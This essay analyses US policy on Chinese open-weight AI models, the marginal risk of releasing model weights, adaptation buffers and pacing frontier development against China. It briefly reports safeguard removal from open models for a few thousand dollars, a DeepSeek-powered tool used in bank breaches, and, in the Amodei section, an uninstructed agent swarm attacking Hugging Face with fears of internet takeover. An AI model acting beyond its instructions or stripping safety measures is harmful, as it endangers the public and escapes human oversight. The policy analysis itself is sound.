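Like an intelligence assessment, the committees' report drew on both public and secret sources. But the two committees' Republican chairmen issued it, and no intelligence agency had to agree with its conclusions. It also makes policy recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 of them in about 50 pages, including an American programme to build competing open models.

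The committees' first finding, of five, is that many American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is "hard to track". The chairmen explain in their foreword that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product without having to disclose where the model came from. They compare this with the Chinese company Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Engineers can find Huawei's radios by inspecting towers, but a renamed model may show no outward sign of its origin.

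The best available figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. In August, 60% of the requests it received from America, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, and most of those were Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports the committees' warning that such data could "drastically understate" the use of these models, because OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run on their own machines. For example, Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its own programming model on Kimi K2.5, and a programmer using Cursor might not know that a Chinese model was involved.

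Ordinary businesses account for most of this hidden use. The committees' main concern is that American companies will depend on Chinese models, so every business user is relevant to it, although hardly any would attack anyone. Uren found the committees "a bit handwavy" about the specific security risks and thought the bigger danger was that cheap Chinese models would outcompete American ones.

One recommendation is an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models inside a product, which would help a government department find out whether its suppliers use a Chinese model. It would cover lawful users but not an attacker with a private copy, so it would improve estimates of dependence much more than estimates of danger. The committees also want to extend an order, made public in October, that banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models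 powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they would bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts.

The chairmen's evidence of danger concerns cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a series of breaches in late September and early October at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are correct, at least one actor was able and willing to carry out an attack with such a tool. The case alone cannot show how many others there are, or whether this attacker would have succeeded with older tools.

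The chairmen add that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest Zhipu model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That is within the $10,000 budget that RAND assigns to an individual professional hacker, so the cost would exclude few serious attackers. Many would not need to spend anything, because the first person to modify a model can publish the result.

The chairmen reject the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity and other critical areas. They cite the American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model had matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools after five months. That is only slightly less than six months, so the report is weak evidence that the lag is shorter than assumed. It is better evidence that a lag of this length is no longer safe, since the open model now has a capability that an American developer had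 withheld.

The Select Committee had given a shorter lag in a 2025 report on DeepSeek. It judged that the American lead was "likely closer to just three months" rather than the often-quoted 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee has therefore cited figures of three, six and 18 months in under two years. The figures could differ because of the tests, the models or the date, and a reader would need to know all three to compare them.

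The 2025 report also shows how intelligence language has spread to documents that aren't held to intelligence standards. In it, the House Select Committee on China considered it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. This phrase means 80% to 90% on the British yardstick, and the nearest terms on the American scale cover 80% to 95%, but neither scale applies to a congressional committee. The committee also wrote that the model "appears" to use stolen American technology, and neither scale gives a percentage for that word.

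### What the public record cannot show

The November report has two public annexes, on Zhipu's links with the Chinese military and on state support for Chinese developers, and a third that is classified. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more classified information on its annual assessment, and the British register summarizes a longer secret document. Readers of the public versions therefore cannot tell whether either government has counted the holders of a dangerous model, or the willing actors among them. Officials may have such a number and keep it secret because it could reveal how they watch people. Or they may have tried to estimate it and found the range too wide to be useful.

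Secrecy also hides how confident the agencies are. A published statement such as "China is the most capable competitor in the AI space" could rest on intercepted test results from unreleased Chinese models or on public rankings. An outside analyst who treats the statement as independent confirmation of those rankings may be counting the same evidence twice.

Even a reader with full access would lack some information, because agencies cannot trace every private copy or observe an intention that a person has never recorded or shared.

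In 1963 Kennedy spoke publicly of 15 or 20 nuclear powers, but the estimates behind the debate stayed classified for decades. Voters could not see that the Defense Department had named eight countries, or that it had listed them for their capabilities without predicting what they would decide.

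## Whether a high count argues against restricting a model

Kennedy used his forecast of 15 or 20 nuclear powers to argue for a ban on nuclear tests. In 2019 OpenAI gave other groups' ability to rebuild GPT-2 as a reason to stop restricting it. Both claimed that many actors had a dangerous capability or soon would, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether to restrict it.

### Two arguments from one number

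The argument against withholding a model goes like this:

1. Many actors can already carry out the harm.
2. One more release would therefore add few.
3. So withholding the model prevents little harm, and it also denies the model to everyone who would use it well.

The argument for withholding starts from the people a release would add:

1. Any large group of new holders may include someone willing to do harm.
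2. Nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public.
3. Each willing actor adds to the expected harm, however many there are already.
4. So a release does lasting damage even if the count is already high.

The second step of the first argument does not follow from the first step. Even if a thousand laboratories can build a model, publishing its weights may give the capability to a hundred thousand people who could never have built it. The step is sound when the people who would download the new model could already download an equally good one. Anthropic argued along these lines when it objected to the June 2026 access order, naming public models that could find the same software flaws.

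The second argument's weak point is the word "may". A tiny fraction of any large group is willing to do harm, so the argument as it stands would justify withholding every model, even harmless ones. It needs an estimate of how many willing actors a release would add and how much the model would help them.

How much one more willing actor matters also depends on the type of harm. The thousandth fraudster costs the public about as much as the first. But if the maker of a widely used program repairs a flaw after the first attack, later attackers gain little from it. Extra attackers can also matter more when there are already many. The US Commerce Department's NTIA warned in 2024 that open models could increase the number of cyberattacks until the police could no longer respond to them.

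### Marginal risk

Analysts usually judge between the two arguments by estimating marginal risk, which is the difference between the expected harm if the developer publishes the model and the expected harm if it doesn't, given existing models, search engines and other tools. In these terms, the first argument is that the difference is small.

NTIA applied this test in its 2024 report on open-weight models. In *Public Safety*, the report's chapter on misuse, the agency accepted much of the second argument. It wrote that published weights let a wider range of people use and extend a model, that a release cannot feasibly be reversed, and that removing the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200. But it found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did.

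NTIA called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear and thought it probably varied with the type of attack and what the attackers could already do. Free hacking tools had been improving for years, and some hackers might not bother to learn a new one. The agency expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and similar deception.

By February 2026 the finding of no uplift had weakened, since several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues still describe marginal risk as one way to assess a release, but warn that it is hard to estimate and that small increases can add up. For example, if each new open model raises the total risk by 5%, each looks acceptable when compared only with the one before it, but the risk is 63% higher after ten releases and 165% higher after twenty. An analyst can avoid this problem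 by also comparing the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date.

The comparison also depends on what other developers will do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. Suppose three companies have equivalent models, and each publishes because it expects the others to. Each can correctly say that the marginal risk of its own release was close to zero, but together they have added a large risk by giving everyone the capability.

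Developers also have options between publishing a model and withholding it. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety. Bengio and colleagues mention releasing a model to progressively larger groups, and removing dangerous material from the training data. They report that this filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

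### What six months of withholding saves

Suppose 1,000 actors can cause some serious harm today, and publishing a model would enable another 100,000 to do so. If its developer withholds it, someone else will publish an equivalent in six months. After that, the count is 101,000 either way, so withholding the model can reduce the risk only during those six months.

Let *N* be the number of capable actors the release would add, *w* the share of them who are willing, and *L* the lag in years before someone else publishes. One willing actor with the capability for one year is a *willing actor-year*. Then

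willing actor-years avoided = N × w × L

If one in 10,000 actors is willing to attack, the release adds ten willing actors, and withholding the model for six months avoids 10 × 0.5 = 5 willing actor-years. If each willing actor carries out an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year, withholding prevents an average of 0.5 successful attacks. Assuming that the attacks are independent and the original 1,000 actors are equally willing, the chance of at least one successful attack in the six months is about 40% with the release and 0.5% without it.

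The table gives the willing actor-years avoided for other values.

| Share willing | Lag of 2 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 | 50 | 150 |

The harm prevented by restricting a model is proportional to both the lag before others reproduce it and the share of people able to use it for a serious attack who would try. The share is far more uncertain. Analysts can measure lags, even if their estimates differ by a factor of several, but nobody has measured the share, and raising it from one in a million to one in a thousand raises the estimate of harm prevented 1,000-fold.

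The formula does not include the 1,000 actors who are already capable. Their number affects the proportional increase, but the saving depends on how many actors the release would add. If 100,000 were already capable and the release would add only 1,000, withholding the model for six months would avoid 0.05 willing actor-years, assuming one actor in 10,000 is willing. That is a hundredth of the earlier saving, so the first argument would be much more convincing.

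New users would not all become capable on the day of release. If they became capable evenly over six months, and at the same rate after the later release by someone else, withholding the model would still avoid five willing actor-years. But only half of that reduction would fall in the first six months, because the counts of capable actors with and without withholding would not be equal until a year had passed.

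The developer has to weigh the harm that withholding the model prevents against what the public loses in the same six months. NTIA noted that companies adapt open models for cyber defence and can run them without sending sensitive data to an outside firm. If such uses would have stopped more than half an attack on average in six months, withholding the model does more harm than good in this example. A developer can recover some of these benefits by giving researchers and defenders supervised access while keeping the weights private.

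A developer that withholds a harmless model loses six months of benefits but can still publish it later. Publishing a dangerous model can't be undone, though Bengio and colleagues note that removing it from the main websites does put off many casual users. This difference makes waiting more attractive when further tests are likely to settle whether the model is dangerous.

### Time to adapt

The example so far treats a month of delay as equally valuable whatever defenders do with it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that the main purpose of delay is to give defenders time to prepare. She agrees that terrorists would use sufficiently capable models and that even one attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects permanent efforts to stop such models from spreading, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability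 falls until almost anyone can afford it.

Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin by watching large stocks, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controlling real nuclear weapons was easier because the material stayed scarce, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that it still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

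Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general availability an *adaptation buffer*. Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, build new capabilities into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting a capability before it appears. She therefore favours restricting access for a while, even though she accepts that the count will become high.

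Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also reduce the harm from a given level of diffusion. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise predicts that the task will shift from denying adversaries computing power to hardening systems against misuse. Restriction and adaptation are compatible, though. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Societal Adaptation*, also wrote with Julian Hazell in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting access to some capabilities will probably become increasingly necessary.

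To see how much preparation matters, suppose there are still ten willing actors and defenders need a year to remove the weaknesses a model can exploit. Defenders start when the developer announces the capability and work at a steady pace. If the developer publishes the weights that day, the targets are half protected on average over the year, so the exposure equals five willing actor-years against unprotected targets. If attackers get the model six months later, half the weaknesses are already gone and the remaining exposure is 1.25 actor-years. The six-month delay therefore prevents 75% of the harm. A three-month delay would prevent 44%, and a full year would prevent all of it.

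If defenders start work only once attackers have the model, the same five willing actor-years come six months later and the delay prevents nothing. A developer that withholds a model without telling anyone what it can do loses most of the benefit of withholding it.

Anthropic followed this reasoning when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but let selected defenders use it first to find weaknesses in their systems. A developer that does this has to guess how long others will take to match the model. Zhipu's open-weight model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools after about five months. If repairs take one year, as in the invented example, a five-month lead would prevent about two-thirds of the harm. A developer that had forecast a one-year lead would have expected to prevent all of it.

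Defenders work at different speeds. A large software company can repair its own products within weeks, but a small hospital is safe only after it installs the repair, and some old equipment never gets one. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google system, Big Sleep, that reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. They also found little concrete evidence on how well most protective measures work against AI-related harm. Toner herself thinks the buffer could be too short, especially if several dangerous capabilities arrive at once or if someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking.

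### Slowing down with a rival behind

The argument about rivals resembles the first argument against withholding. If China will soon have the same capability, American restraint may seem to gain little. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

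He also set a limit. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. A simple model shows what the limit implies. Let *L* be the American lead in months, and suppose that China continues at its normal pace while American developers drop to a fraction *f* of theirs. China draws level after

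T = L / (1 − f)

Epoch AI's average for the American lead over China is seven months. With that lead, if the Americans halted completely, China would catch up in seven months. At half speed, they would have 14 months before China caught up, but would make seven months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, they would delay their own progress by seven months, so slowing more gently doesn't increase the total delay. The year or two that Amodei wants would require a lead of 12 to 24 months.

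Amodei wants to enlarge the lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists his proposed measures, including tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against smuggling and remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft of weights. He believes they could widen the lead over three to five years. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet, in which case much of the extra lead might come too late. The Chinese state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check his argument against other people's estimates.

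China probably would not keep its normal pace if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as now, if they could not follow American work. Following includes distillation, buying training data at lower prices a few months later, and reading about methods that others have tested. If American progress at half speed also slowed China to three-quarters of its normal pace, a seven-month lead would last 28 months, and American developers could delay their own progress by 14 months before China caught up. The three-quarters figure is only an illustration, because there is little evidence on how much following helps.

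Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lag in months is the wrong measure of the American advantage. He estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By that estimate, an American laboratory that had used up its lead could still match China's pace with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and is weaker if China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

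Slowing the frontier can also shorten Toner's buffer. If American developers would reach a dangerous capability in January and a Chinese developer would publish an equivalent in August, defenders have seven months to prepare with the American model. If the Americans slow down and reach it in April, while the Chinese developer keeps to its schedule, defenders have only four. Withholding a finished model from the public avoids this drawback because the developer can still give it to defenders.

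Qian accepts that the United States is ahead but doubts that any lead would persuade Washington to slow down. On a trip there, she heard several people say that stricter controls would put the country further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and no one seemed to have a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". She warns that "get ahead first" could then become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

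Amodei's essay allows a rough answer of 12 to 24 months, if China neither slows down nor agrees to limits. A cautious government would add a few months in case a rival had an unreleased model. Qian says nobody names such a figure because officials also worry about Chinese advantages in electricity, talent and data, most of which she thinks matter little at the frontier. A larger measured lead would not remove those worries. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI wins".
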